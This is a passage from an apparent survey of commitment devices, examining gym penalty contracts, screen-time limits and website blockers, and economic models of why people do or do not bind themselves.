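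One part of the questionnaire offered members a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never be larger, so its only advantage was the incentive to go. Members who chose it without being certain of going 12 times risked losing the $80. Members in the first two of the study's three waves also made this choice for 8 visits and for 16. The researchers told members that one question, picked at random, would decide what they received, so every answer might count.

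Of the gym members, 64% accepted a condition of 8 visits, 49% accepted 12 and 32% accepted 16. These rates are typical when researchers supply the money. Carrera and colleagues list earlier studies of penalty contracts, in which take-up averaged 47% when the researchers' money was at stake and 22% when people risked their own.

In the third wave, the researchers gave some members the $80 incentive for 12 visits whether or not they had wanted it. Those who had chosen the contract made 3.5 more visits than they otherwise would have, and their chance of reaching 12 rose from 22% to 65%.

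Gym members who had turned the contract down responded just as strongly as those who had chosen it, with four extra visits, so choosing the contract did not identify the people it would affect. This complicates the conclusion economists usually draw from successful contracts, that people know their own weakness and benefit from a way to restrain it. In Chennai, by contrast, the rickshaw drivers who chose to be paid for sobriety seem to have been the ones on whom the payments worked best.

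### Contracts to go less

The researchers also offered members the reverse contract, a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went to the gym fewer than 12 times. In the first two waves, they offered the same choice with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits. Few people who join a gym want help going less often, so if people accept commitment contracts only to carry out their plans, very few should accept these contracts.

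| Target over four weeks | Took the contract to reach it | Took the contract to stay below it | Share of those who took the first who also took the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Between 27% and 34% of members took a contract to go to the gym less. Some might have had a reason, such as a student who spends too long on the treadmill before exams. But nearly half of the members who accepted a penalty for going fewer than 12 times also accepted a penalty for going 12 times or more (last column). This is harder to explain, because nobody can have a plan that both contracts would help with.

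Gym members who took a contract to make at least 12 visits were more likely than average to also take one to make fewer than 12 (43%, compared with 31% of all members). The same was true at 8 and 16 visits. Differences in how much members want to exercise don't explain this, because if some wanted to exercise more and others less, those who took one contract should have been less likely than average to take the other.

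Carrera and colleagues attribute this to two causes, either of which would lead the same people to accept both contracts. The first is valuation noise. The contracts are hard to value, and people who misjudge them badly will sometimes accept a bad one, whether it encourages more exercise or less. The second is that some people like to say yes, feel that they ought to, or assume that researchers would not offer something useless.

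Careless reading is a less likely explanation. The questionnaire underlined "at least 12" in one contract and "11 or fewer" in the other. Members who expected to go often thought they were more likely to meet the first condition and less likely to meet the second, which they would not have thought if they had confused the two. This was also true among members who took both contracts. Only 3.5% failed an attention check, and 95% answered two arithmetic questions correctly, far above the rate in the general population. Excluding everyone who failed a check lowered the share taking contracts to go less only from 31% to 30%.

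Members who expected to exceed the limit by two or even four visits were nearly as likely as members in general to accept the contract to stay below 12 visits. Acceptance therefore probably did not come only from members the contract would not affect, such as those who never go more than five times.

The experiment doesn't show that everyone who takes a contract is confused. Slightly more than half of the members who took a contract to go more refused the matching contract to go less, and many of them may have known what they wanted. At 12 visits, about 21% of all members took both contracts, 28% took only the contract to go more, and 10% took only the one to go less. If the 10% were mostly making mistakes, some of the 28% probably were too, since errors that lead people to take one contract should also lead people to take the other.

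### What people will pay to be pushed

Carrera and colleagues proposed a different way to find out whether people want to change their own behaviour. They asked gym members how often they would go if they were paid for each visit, and how much that incentive was worth to them, at six rates from $1 to $12 a visit.

Suppose a woman expects to go to the gym 12 times if she earns $2 a visit and 13 times if she earns $3. The higher rate gives her an extra $1 for each of the 12 visits she would have made anyway. She would make the thirteenth visit for $3 but not for $2, so she must need between $2 and $3 to make up for the effort, after counting what she gets out of the visit. She therefore gains about 50 cents from it. If she had no present bias, the higher rate would be worth about $12.50 to her.

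Now suppose she would pay $14.50 for it. The extra $2 is what Carrera and colleagues call the behaviour change premium, meaning the amount a person will pay for an incentive beyond what it is worth to her as income. She pays it because she wants her later self to make the thirteenth visit and does not expect to make it unprompted. In symbols, for a rise of Δ in the payment per visit,

premium = (increase in what she would pay) ÷ Δ − (average number of visits she expects at the two rates)

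which here is 14.50 ÷ 1 − 12.5 = 2. A premium of zero means that she values the incentive only as money.

To get honest answers, the researchers drew a fixed payment at random and compared it with the value the member had stated. If her value was higher, she got the incentive. Otherwise, she got the fixed payment. Her answer decided which one she received but not how large the payment was, so she had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

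For each $1 added to the payment per visit, members would on average pay $1.20 more than the income was worth. They expected each extra $1 to bring about 0.67 more visits, so they would pay about $1.78 for each additional visit. These figures exclude the step from no payment to $1 a visit. Even members who expected that first dollar to change nothing offered to pay extra for it, which suggests that some of them liked the idea of an incentive. Including this step raises the figure to $3.00 per additional visit. At the higher rates, members who expected no change in their behaviour would pay about $0 extra, as expected if the extra payment reflects a wish to be pushed to go more often.

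Errors distort the premium less than they distort a yes-or-no choice. If one member overvalues an incentive by $5 and another undervalues it by $5, the average is still correct. Errors in a yes-or-no choice do not cancel out when few people want the option. In an example from Carrera and colleagues, 5% of people want an option and 10% of all choices are mistakes, so about 14% choose it, most of them by mistake.

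The method loses this advantage when it is applied to one person. Individual premiums had a standard deviation of about $7 around an average of $1.20, and 34% of the separate measurements were negative. Taken literally, a negative premium means that the member wanted to exercise less. Carrera and colleagues treat most of these as errors, so the method gives a fair estimate of how much a group wants to change its behaviour but is a poor guide to whether a particular member does.

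At the group level, the premium was related to other signs that people recognised a problem. It was higher among members whose goal for the month was well above what they expected to manage, and among those who predicted their own attendance more accurately. Take-up of contracts to attend more often was less closely related to these signs. It rose by only about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation in the gap between goal and expectation, though the link was statistically clear. It differed by only 2 points for each standard deviation in the premium. Members who most overestimated how often they would go were also more likely to take a contract, although they were the least aware of their weakness.

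### Why knowing better can mean signing less

Members had expected to go 11.5 times in the four weeks without any payment, but those who received no payment went 7.2 times. Before asking the other questions, the researchers showed a random half of the members a chart of their own visits over the past 20 weeks. In the first wave, the chart did not affect their predictions. In the later waves, the researchers also asked these members to estimate their weekly average from the chart and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This lowered their predictions.

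The improved lesson about members' own weakness raised the behaviour change premium, the value they put on a push to go more, from $0.66 to about $2 for each $1 added to the rate. Among members who had not seen the lesson, 52% took a contract to go more, and the lesson lowered that share by about 8 percentage points.

Suppose a gym visit brings 10 units of benefit later, and the effort of going is 4 on a good day, 7 on a tired day, and 20 on a day with flu or a deadline. The three kinds of day are equally common. Looking ahead, a member wants to go on good days and tired days. Someone offers her a contract under which she loses 2 units for each day she doesn't go.

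If she believes her β is 0.65, she expects to skip the gym on a tired day without the contract, because 0.65 × 10 = 6.5, which is less than 7. With the contract she expects to go, because avoiding the penalty raises the discounted benefit to 0.65 × 12 = 7.8, which is more than 7. She expects the contract to gain her 3 on tired days and lose her 2 on terrible ones. Tired and terrible days are equally common, so the contract looks worth signing.

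Now she learns that her β is really 0.5. On a tired day under the contract, she would value going to the gym at only 0.5 × 12 = 6, less than the effort of 7, so she would stay at home and pay the penalty. She would lose 2 on two days out of three and gain nothing, so she is right to refuse the contract. A larger stake doesn't help. A penalty of more than 4 would get her to the gym on tired days, but she would gain only 3 on each of those days and lose more than 4 on every terrible day. Everyone has some terrible days, and excusing only those would require somebody to judge excuses, as the Green Bank did for its locked accounts by asking for documents.

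Carrera and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. When there is a fair chance that going to the gym will not be worth the effort, people with present bias should not want a penalty contract, and the more clearly they see their bias, the worse such a contract looks to them. On this account, much of the demand at the gym came from people misjudging what the contracts were worth, and the lesson reduced demand by making the contracts look worse. A person who declines a contract may therefore understand her self-control problem better than one who signs.

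### What signing cost

Carrera and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.55 from members' predictions, their visits and what they would pay for incentives. Members expected to act as though it were 0.84, so they foresaw only about a third of their present bias. They valued the later benefit of one visit at an estimated $9.66. Beforehand, they would want to go whenever the effort came to less than that. They expected to go when it was below about $8.10 (0.84 × 9.66), but on the day they went only when it was below about $5.30 (0.55 × 9.66).

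The members who chose contracts were little different. Those who took the 12-visit contract had an estimated β of 0.50 and expected it to be 0.81. The lesson about overestimating attendance lowered members' expected β from 0.86 to 0.78 but left their actual β unchanged at 0.54. This supports the researchers' view that the lesson changed members' beliefs about themselves and not how much they cared about exercise.

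The researchers used these estimates to calculate what the contracts were worth to the people who signed them. On average, signers were worse off by $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for 12 visits and $10.51 for 16. They gained from exercising more, but a substantial share missed the target and forfeited $80, and many of the others put off going until late in the month and then went on days when it was hardly worth the effort. The researchers measured these gains and losses by members' long-run preferences, the ones they hold before the moment of choice, so the contracts did badly even by the preferences people had when they signed.

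Whoever runs the scheme can spend the forfeited money on something else. Counting it as a transfer rather than a loss, the 12-visit contract produced a net benefit of $1.21 for each member who received the offer. Paying every member $1.90 a visit would have produced the same number of extra visits and a net benefit of $4.39. A payment for each visit encourages people evenly through the month, while the contract's incentive is strongest near the deadline and affects only those who sign.

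Carrera and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to other settings. They studied the members of one gym and one kind of contract, and other contracts might leave signers better off. They did not measure how uncertain members were about their coming month, although in their theory the value of a contract depends heavily on that uncertainty. Economists also disagree about whether long-run preferences are the right standard. The $80 at stake was not small for such an experiment, but the researchers regard the stakes in the Philippine savings trial and the Chennai trial as larger. People may value an offer more carefully when more is at stake, so the results of those trials may have been less noisy. But the gym's members were probably better with numbers than the participants in those trials, and so less likely to misjudge what they were signing.

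## Website blockers and screen-time limits

The gym members chose a contract once and were then bound by it. Someone who limits her own phone use reaches the limit on most days, and each time she can stop, give herself more minutes or delete the limit. Her phone therefore records far more decisions than a contract does, and probably more lapses. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people who tried to resist television or social media gave in 76% of the time, compared with about 30% for smoking and for alcohol.

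### From reminders to blocks with no override

Digital tools differ mainly in how hard it is to get past them.

| Tool | What it does | How the user gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Screen Time | Shows a message when the day's time for an app is up | Taps "Ignore Limit" |
| one sec | Delays the opening of an app for a short time | Waits |
| LocknType | Puts distracting apps behind a typing task | Types a string of digits |
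| Phone Dashboard | Closes an app when its daily limit arrives | In most versions, waits up to 20 minutes |
| GoalKeeper | Locks the phone for longer and longer periods after the user exceeds a time goal | Waits for the lockout to end |
| Freedom | Blocks websites | Has no override |

Website blockers and screen-time limits range from soft commitments, such as a message the user can dismiss with one tap, to hard ones, such as a block with no override. Tools in between take a little time or effort to bypass.

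Suppose an hour of videos at bedtime has the same values as the evening's gambling in the earlier example, with tiredness the next day as the harm. At bedtime the hour is worth +1 to the viewer, and tapping "Ignore Limit" takes almost no effort, so she taps it. A strict block would stop her, but it would also stop her on an evening when she needs a video about changing a flat tyre. After a few evenings like that, she may delete the blocker and lose its protection on the other nights.

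*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which people often dismissed timers, switched off reminders or abandoned lockout apps because they felt too controlled. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which strict lockouts worked better than notifications but frustrated many users. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) describes losing users as a persistent problem for these tools in general. Losing users also distorts the evidence, because the people still using a strict blocker after six months are mostly those it suits.

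### A limit that starts tomorrow

The largest experiment on the subject, reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2022), used a design between the two extremes. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020. The advertisements did not mention phones or social media, so they should not have attracted people already worried about their use. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded how long they spent in each app. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 of the average participant's 333 minutes a day on the phone.

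The researchers gave a random 60% of participants a version of Phone Dashboard that let them set a daily limit for any app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When a user reached a limit, the app closed, but most users could "snooze" the limit to get more time. The researchers randomly assigned users to wait 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes before a snooze took effect, or to have no snooze option.

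Under the next-day rule, someone who wanted another hour of videos tonight gained nothing by raising her limit tonight. The change would only allow her an extra hour tomorrow, which is worth −2 to her today, so present bias gave her no reason to make it. About 89% of the group set a binding limit at some point and 78% still had one in the last three weeks, so at least 11% had loosened or removed theirs. They could have done so without any immediate temptation, so their decision is better evidence of a change of mind than tapping "Ignore Limit" would be.

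Snooze delays work in a similar way. If a strong urge lasts only a few minutes, a user will see an extra hour that starts in 20 minutes much as she would see one tomorrow, and she will turn it down. Someone with a real reason to use the app will wait. This only works if the urge fades before the delay ends. In their policy paper *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) call the right amount of friction an open question, and they have not yet published their comparison of the five versions.

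### Where the minutes went

Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits used the six apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than the control group. The limits they set would have required a much larger cut.

| Average for people who could set limits | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Cut that the limits would have made in participants' earlier use, across all apps | 53 |
| Actual fall in use of the six apps | 22 |
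| Rise in use of other apps on the same phone | 12 |
| Reported rise in use of the six apps on other devices | 4 |

Allcott and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 53 and 22 to snoozing. About half of the time saved went to other apps, so total time on the phone fell by only about 10 minutes a day, or 3%. The increase in time spent on other devices is less certain, because participants estimated it themselves and it is only marginally significant.

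Whether this counts as success depends on what people wanted. Someone who wanted to use Facebook less has succeeded even if she now plays more chess on her phone, but someone who wanted to sleep earlier has mostly failed. The researchers also offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from the six apps over three weeks. Their use of those apps fell by 56 minutes a day, with no detectable rise in their use of other apps. Nobody has explained why the payments, unlike the limits, did not have this side effect.

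### What the limits were worth

Three weeks after the limits became available, the researchers asked participants to choose between keeping the limit function for another three weeks and receiving various sums of money instead. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep it. About 58% would give up some money, and 20% would give up more than $10.

The design of the question probably pushed the average up. The sums ran from $20 down to −$1, so a careless participant who had no use for the limits could overstate their value by $20 but understate it by only about $1. However, the researchers also estimated the cost of overuse from people's behaviour and got a similar figure, $4.62 over three weeks.

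That estimate is based on a comparison of limits with payments. Paying people $2.50 for each hour they cut reduced use by 56 minutes a day. Limits reduced it by about 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks, the same effect as a payment of about $1.09 an hour (2.50 × 24.3 ÷ 56). In the researchers' model, an hour on these apps therefore seems $1.09 more valuable at the moment of use than it did beforehand. This gap plays the role of β in the earlier examples.

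Habit enlarges the effect, because using less now makes it easier to use less later. After their payments ended, people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the following three. With this feedback in the model, removing the temptation eventually cuts use by 48 minutes a day instead of 24. That is 31% of the original 153 minutes, so the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

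The 31% is a projection, unlike the 16%, which was measured. If habit worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues note this and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded. In other respects the 31% estimate is cautious. It assumes that the limits removed all temptation, although people often snoozed them, and most of the researchers' alternative calculations give larger effects. The estimates also vary widely between people. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

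Participants predicted their own use fairly accurately. People in the control group underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. In the model, this implies that people underestimate their temptation by a quarter. Gym members, by contrast, foresaw only about a third of their present bias.

In the 2026 policy paper, the researchers repeat several warnings about the experiment. It took place at the start of the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before. Short-form video has grown enormously since then, and nobody knows how well limits set in 2020 would hold against it. The participants were volunteers, aged 34 on average, and do not represent American adults, though weighting the sample to look more like the population raises the estimate. The most important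 warning for inferring preferences from these choices is that participants had help setting their limits. In the surveys, the researchers asked them how much time they would ideally spend on each app, showed them how to set limits and encouraged them to match the limits to those ideals. The researchers expect that simply offering the function would have had less effect.

### Do the gym study's doubts apply?

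Nearly half of the gym members who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less, which suggests that people sometimes accept commitment devices by mistake or to please researchers. Allcott and colleagues think this worry applies less to their own experiment, for three reasons.

Gym members answered a question about an unfamiliar contract once, whereas phone users set limits repeatedly and kept them for 12 weeks. This is good evidence against valuation noise, because anyone who misjudged what a limit would be like found out the next day and could remove it. It is weaker evidence against inertia, since a limit stays in force until somebody changes it, like a name on the Czech gambling register. Unlike people on the register, however, phone users get warnings with five minutes and one minute left. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the final week, six weeks after the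 last survey, so the limits were still changing behaviour. The 78% figure for binding limits sounds stronger than it is, because a limit counts as binding if it would have cut the person's earlier use of a single app by any amount, even if it would have applied on only a few days.

The researchers also found signs of self-control problems using a method that the gym study recommends. Participants chose between the $2.50-an-hour bonus and fixed sums of money, which tested whether they would give up income for the pressure to cut down. Their valuations of the bonus implied even larger self-control problems than the limits did, and 24% said they had favoured the bonus to give themselves an incentive, even if it might pay less. Only about five people's choices counted, but participants did not know the odds.

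This reply is sound, but it doesn't address the doubt Carrera and colleagues raised. They accepted that gym members were, on average, willing to pay for a push to exercise, but doubted that taking up a commitment device shows which people want that push. An average taken from the bonus cannot resolve that doubt for screen-time limits either.

The researchers found that people who set tighter limits also reported more signs of addiction, wanted to cut down by more and put a higher value on the bonus, whereas the corresponding links at the gym were weak. Random errors could not produce this pattern, but a wish to please the researchers could, because it might lead someone to describe herself as addicted, set tight limits and praise the bonus. The limits also seemed to reduce recorded use more among people who had said beforehand that they wanted help. That would be harder to fake, but the difference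 was less certain statistically.

The researchers did not offer phone users a device for using their phones more, so the experiment has no counterpart to the contract for going to the gym less. The first survey provides a rough substitute. Before anyone mentioned the limit function, 34% of participants said they were not at all interested in setting time limits on their apps. Only 11% of those who could set limits never set a binding one, so at least 23% of that group must have said they had no interest and then set one anyway. Some had probably never thought about setting limits until someone made it easy, which is how the researchers explain the high take-up. Others may have just followed the on-screen instructions.

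Limits also put less at risk than penalty contracts, which is another reason many more people accepted them. A gym member who knew her own weakness had good reason to refuse the contract, since a week of flu could cost her $80. Most phone users with a limit lose a few minutes at worst on a bad day, so even someone who sees her self-control problem clearly can accept one. But because a limit puts so little at risk, accepting one is weaker evidence of a strong wish to be restricted.

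Outside the experiment, few people make this choice. Only 5% of the original participants already used an app to limit their phone use, and the researchers excluded them. The built-in tools are hard to find in settings menus, so not using them is weak evidence that people don't want limits, since they may not know the tools exist. The policy paper suggests that governments could require platforms to offer limits prominently or switch them on by default. Leaving a default limit on, however, would also be weak evidence of what the phone's owner wanted.

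### Pauses and pop-ups

Some very weak tools work surprisingly well. Ahmed and colleagues report that 280 people in a six-week field experiment with one sec, an app that inserts a short wait before another app opens and offers to cancel, opened the target apps 57% less often. The figure covers openings, not time spent, and people may have stayed longer once inside. But a pause of a few seconds can hardly outweigh a strong desire, so much of the opening must have been habit, and giving it up is not evidence of a struggle.

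In a September 2026 study, Meinhardt and colleagues had 104 people install an app that interrupted them after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling through short videos. The app showed a pop-up suggesting a break, gradually made the video harder to see, or made the phone vibrate more and more strongly. The pop-up was the easiest to dismiss, yet it got people to stop soonest. It worked especially well for highly impulsive people, who might seem the least likely to follow a suggestion. People who ignored it and kept scrolling soon came to rate it much lower. The study lasted only a week and had no comparison without interruptions, so it cannot show how soon people would have stopped by themselves.

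People who stop at a screen-time pop-up had only a weak desire to continue. People who dismiss it are harder to classify, because they may be acting on a strong urge or on a considered wish to keep watching.

Weak limits can also backfire. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, an article in the Techno Sapiens newsletter, describes experiments in which people who set themselves a time limit generally spent longer on an app than people without one. Very low limits were the exception: people who had to choose a limit between 10 and 40 seconds for a five-minute task spent less time than the control group. A generous limit may act as an allowance, so that someone who would have stopped after two minutes feels entitled to four. The tasks were tiny, and the larger phone experiment found the opposite on average, but a high limit is at least poor evidence that someone wants to cut down.

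Wellspent is an app that shows a full-screen message when people reach limits they set for the apps that trouble them most. In a randomised trial by Mertens and colleagues, described in *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, Wellspent reduced time on those apps and problematic smartphone use overall. It did not significantly reduce problematic use of social media apps or increase people's confidence in their self-control.

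Some people also drop a blocker because it doesn't help them. In *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression*, Eddington, Poulsen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 students to silence their phone notifications during about half of their programming assignments, which the researchers chose largely at random. The students could turn notifications back on at any time. With notifications off, most took fewer breaks of five minutes or more, but a few took more, and very few were unaffected. Research cited in the paper suggests that people who worry about missing a message may check their phones more often when the phones are silent. Such a student has a good reason, unrelated to temptation, to turn notifications back on.

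### Asking to be asked again

The HabitLab platform helps people spend less time online, using measures of varying difficulty. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, analysed the logs of more than 8,000 users and found that most start with difficult measures and gradually switch to easier ones. Many repeatedly chose to decide again on their next visit rather than save the easy setting, apparently expecting to go back to a harder one.

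Present bias predicts that a user will pick the easy measure for this visit but not want to make it permanent. A difficult measure is annoying now and pays off later, so she puts it off at each visit, like a patient who means to take her disulfiram tomorrow. If she had simply decided that the difficult measures were not worth it, she would have saved the easy setting to avoid being asked again.

People may also choose "Ask me later" to dismiss the question, or to keep their options open if they are unsure what they will want next week. The choice is therefore only moderate evidence that they still want the harder measure, but it does count against reading the drift as a considered rejection of it.

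The original setting may not show what people want either. They chose it before they knew how annoying it would be, perhaps on a day when they were especially fed up with themselves, as some of the Croatian gamblers who asked for a permanent ban may have been. If a user slips from the hardest setting to a middling one and stays there for months, she may have chosen the middling one at the start if she'd had more experience. Asking her on a Sunday afternoon to set Monday's difficulty, when neither the annoyance nor the pleasure is immediate, would help to show whether she prefers the middling setting or switched to it on impulse.

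### A switch between two versions of YouTube

For some people, the time limit they set never accurately described what they wanted. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users, 71% of whom wanted to change something about how they used it. Only 37% of the changes they named were about spending less time. About half were about what they watched, such as seeing more educational videos or fewer meaningless ones, and a time limit cannot help with those.

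The researchers then built SwitchTube, an app for watching YouTube videos, and 46 people who wanted to change their habits used it for three weeks. For one week they used a version called Explore, which opened on a page of recommended videos and played the next one automatically. For another week they used Focus, which opened on a search box and hid the recommendations. In the last week they could switch between the two at any time for free. In economic terms this switch is barely a commitment, and the researchers thought it might just let people return to the distracting version.

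| After each use, on a scale of 1 to 7 (median) | Explore | Focus | Free switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

People switched a median of 8.5 times in the week, and in interviews they mostly gave reasons other than giving in to temptation. Some were curious about the difference between the versions or wanted to see something new. Others chose the version that suited the occasion, such as Focus to search for help with a flat tyre and Explore to look for entertainment. People often searched in Focus, watched the video they had come for, and then turned on Explore to see related ones. If Focus is treated as the commitment, that last step counts as a breach, even though the user had already done what she came to do.

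The trial supports the free switch less firmly than the table suggests. Satisfaction was the only measure on which it scored significantly higher than Focus. Participants always tried it last, when they knew the app better and were about to finish. Explore was also an artificially poor alternative, because its recommendations were not personalised and the researchers added the word "viral" to every search in it. YouTube's real recommendations, which the company tunes to keep people watching, might have made the switch much harder to use well. The researchers also did not measure how much time people spent on YouTube itself.

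Even so, the trial shows that people can lift a restriction and later return to it without abandoning their purpose. Ahmed and colleagues found something similar when 21 people rated 1,445 social media sessions over a week. Regret depended about twice as strongly on the gap between intended and actual time as on the length of the session. Someone who overrides a 30-minute limit to spend a planned hour on a friend's holiday photos may therefore regret it less than someone who meant to check one message and stayed for 25 minutes, never reaching the limit.

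## What the five cases share and where they differ

The five devices differ in several ways that affect how much an observer can learn from what people do after they sign up. For example, someone who overrides a screen-time limit tonight can resume it tomorrow, but a smoker who fails her urine test loses her savings for good.

| | Gambling registers | Disulfiram | Locked savings | Penalty contracts | Blockers and screen limits |
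|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the person | No fee, but no licensed betting | Side effects, and illness after drinking | No extra interest, and no access to the money | The stake, if they fail | Usually nothing |
| Who else is involved | The register, betting companies, sometimes a spouse | A doctor, often someone who watches each dose | The bank, sometimes relatives who want the money | Whoever checks the result and holds the stake | Often nobody |
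| Leaving early | Rarely possible, though offshore sites take bets | Possible after some days without the drug | Only in a documented emergency | Not possible, though smokers could stop adding to the stake | Usually possible after a tap, a wait or a night |
| How often they choose | Once a term | At every dose | Once, and again at every deposit | Once | Whenever they reach the limit |
| What they do while bound | 38% to 68% of users in Swedish samples gambled | Few drink on the drug, but many stop taking it | Half never add to the first deposit | About a third of smokers pass the first test | They use the chosen apps 16% less and other apps more |
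| What they do once free | Most poker players return, and most of those exclude themselves again | Many drink again, but most of them stay in treatment | Nearly all leave the money in place | About half the smokers who passed fail to confirm it six months later | No good figures |

These figures describe particular groups, such as one bank's clients or one clinic's patients, and may not hold for everyone who uses the device.

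In all five cases, many people sign up freely and then do what they meant to avoid, or fail to do what they meant to do. But people who lapse seldom give up on the device for good. If the wish to give in had simply replaced the wish to resist, fewer poker players and drinkers would come back to it. Penalty contracts may be an exception, because the trials did not offer signers a second contract.

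Lapses also take different amounts of effort. Forgetfulness or a bad month can explain a missed deposit or tablet, but not a new account at an offshore betting site.

### Why some devices attract more people

Suchy and Toussaert (2024) collected more than 50 economics studies of the take-up of commitment devices in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?* and found rates from 11% to 93%. Much of this variation probably comes from how much people stood to lose. In the Philippines, 11% of the smokers staked their own money, while about half the gym members accepted a condition on $80 from the researchers, and 89% of the American phone users set a limit that put almost nothing at risk.

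Convenience and encouragement probably help too, as when a collector visits smokers or researchers help people to set up their limits.

Take-up may also depend on how researchers ask. According to Suchy and Toussaert, take-up tends to be highest when people rank several options, lower when they choose directly between two, and lowest when they name a price. They call this evidence suggestive at best, because the studies also differed in whom they asked and what they offered.

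### The commitment puzzle

Outside experiments, people seem to bind themselves less often than present bias would predict. To explain why, Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, models a person with a one-time chore, such as joining a pension plan. The chore takes an hour, which costs her between $0 and $40 depending on how busy she is that day, and $20 on average. She learns each day's cost only on that day. Every day of delay costs her another $5. Her present-bias parameter, β, is 0.7, and she knows it.

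She can bind herself to do the chore tomorrow, at an average cost of $20. If she stays free, Laibson's equations imply that she will wait for a day when the chore costs less than about $14.70. Her expected total, including the cost of waiting, is then about $16, compared with $15 for someone without present bias, so procrastination costs her only about $1. She refuses the deadline, even though she fully understands her bias, because it would make her do the chore even on a busy day and cost her about $4 more than staying free.

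If the chore always cost between $10 and $30, waiting for a good day would gain her less. Staying free would cost her about $21.20, and she would accept the deadline. But if she thought her β was 0.85, she would expect staying free to cost about $19.60 and would refuse. Even if she knew her β, the deadline would save her only about $1.20, so she would not pay more than that for it. Laibson roughly estimates that setting up a commitment contract costs $5, counting both the trouble and any fee.

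In his model, uncertainty about the future, naivety and the direct cost of a device each reduce demand for commitment, and together they can remove it. He adds that commitment would be worthwhile with other reasonable numbers, and that free or nearly free devices may still attract people. His example is about postponing a chore, whereas someone trying to stop gambling probably loses less by giving up flexibility, because few evenings provide a good reason to gamble.

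In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) calls a related question the "commitment puzzle". Employers and universities impose deadlines, progress reports and attendance rules that help people work when they would rather put it off, yet they don't advertise these restrictions. If people understood their own weakness, they would value such rules and firms would advertise them. If people had no idea of it, firms could make more money by exploiting them than by helping them.

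Laibson answers that people are largely naive but choose employers and universities by reputation and past experience. An employer whose deadlines make its staff productive and well paid will have a good reputation, so people join it without wanting the deadlines. Their decision to join is therefore hardly evidence that they wanted to be bound.

Laibson cites an experiment by Fedyk as evidence of naivety. Fedyk estimated her participants' average β at 0.82. The participants put other people's β at 0.87, which is nearly right, but their own at 1.03, so they foresaw no present bias in themselves.

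Laibson could name only a few devices on the market that people use purely to restrict themselves, including the website blocker Freedom and alarm clocks that jump off the bedside table. He has saved thousands of hours by deleting a chess app. His list omits gambling registers, perhaps because they are not commercial products. The registers are free to join, so their popularity fits his earlier prediction about free devices.

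### What the absence of a device shows

A person without a commitment device may have no conflict to resolve, or she may not foresee one. She may want to keep her options open, find the device too much trouble or never have heard of it. She may also already restrict herself in ways that leave no record. Bryan and colleagues mention people who cut up their credit cards, keep no alcohol in the house or take a fixed amount of cash to a party.

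Many people who struggle with self-control don't use a formal commitment device. Bryan and colleagues cite American figures showing that 44% of adult smokers stopped smoking for at least a day in 2006 while trying to quit. But few smokers accept a contract that puts their own money at stake.

Refusing a device may even be a sign of conflict. DiTraglia and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which the people whose choices changed most over time were the least likely to want commitment. Carrera and colleagues show that, once we allow for naivety, uncertainty and errors, we can't use take-up to put a minimum or maximum on people's present bias.

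Some people value the freedom to decide later. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes an experiment on privacy choices in which 10% of participants accepted a smaller voucher to settle the matter at once, while 14.4% gave something up to be able to decide later. A value learner would misread the second group if it treated every lack of a commitment device as an oversight.

Refusing a commitment device is most informative about a person's preferences when the device is free, familiar and easy to undo. If a woman has used a free screen-time limit for a month and decides on a quiet Sunday to remove it starting Monday, cost, ignorance and temptation are unlikely to explain her choice. She may still be overconfident about managing without it.

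### Telling a lasting wish from a mistake

Five tests can help to distinguish a lasting wish to be bound from valuation noise, social pressure or a mistake.

Charging for a commitment device excludes people who would accept anything free, because someone who pays must think the device is worth something. It does not exclude people who greatly overestimate the device's value, or a man whose wife insists on it.

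**Refusing the opposite.** One test of whether people want a commitment device is whether they refuse one that pushes the other way. People who accept a device by mistake, or because they like to say yes, will often accept its opposite too. Nearly half of the gym members who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. The test does not detect pressure, since a man who signs a gambling self-exclusion register to please his wife would presumably refuse a contract to gamble more.

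A person who renews a commitment device knows what living with it is like and is less likely to be acting on brief regret. The renewal has to be active to show this, because people also stay on registers through inertia. Even active renewal may reflect continuing pressure from a spouse rather than a sincere wish.

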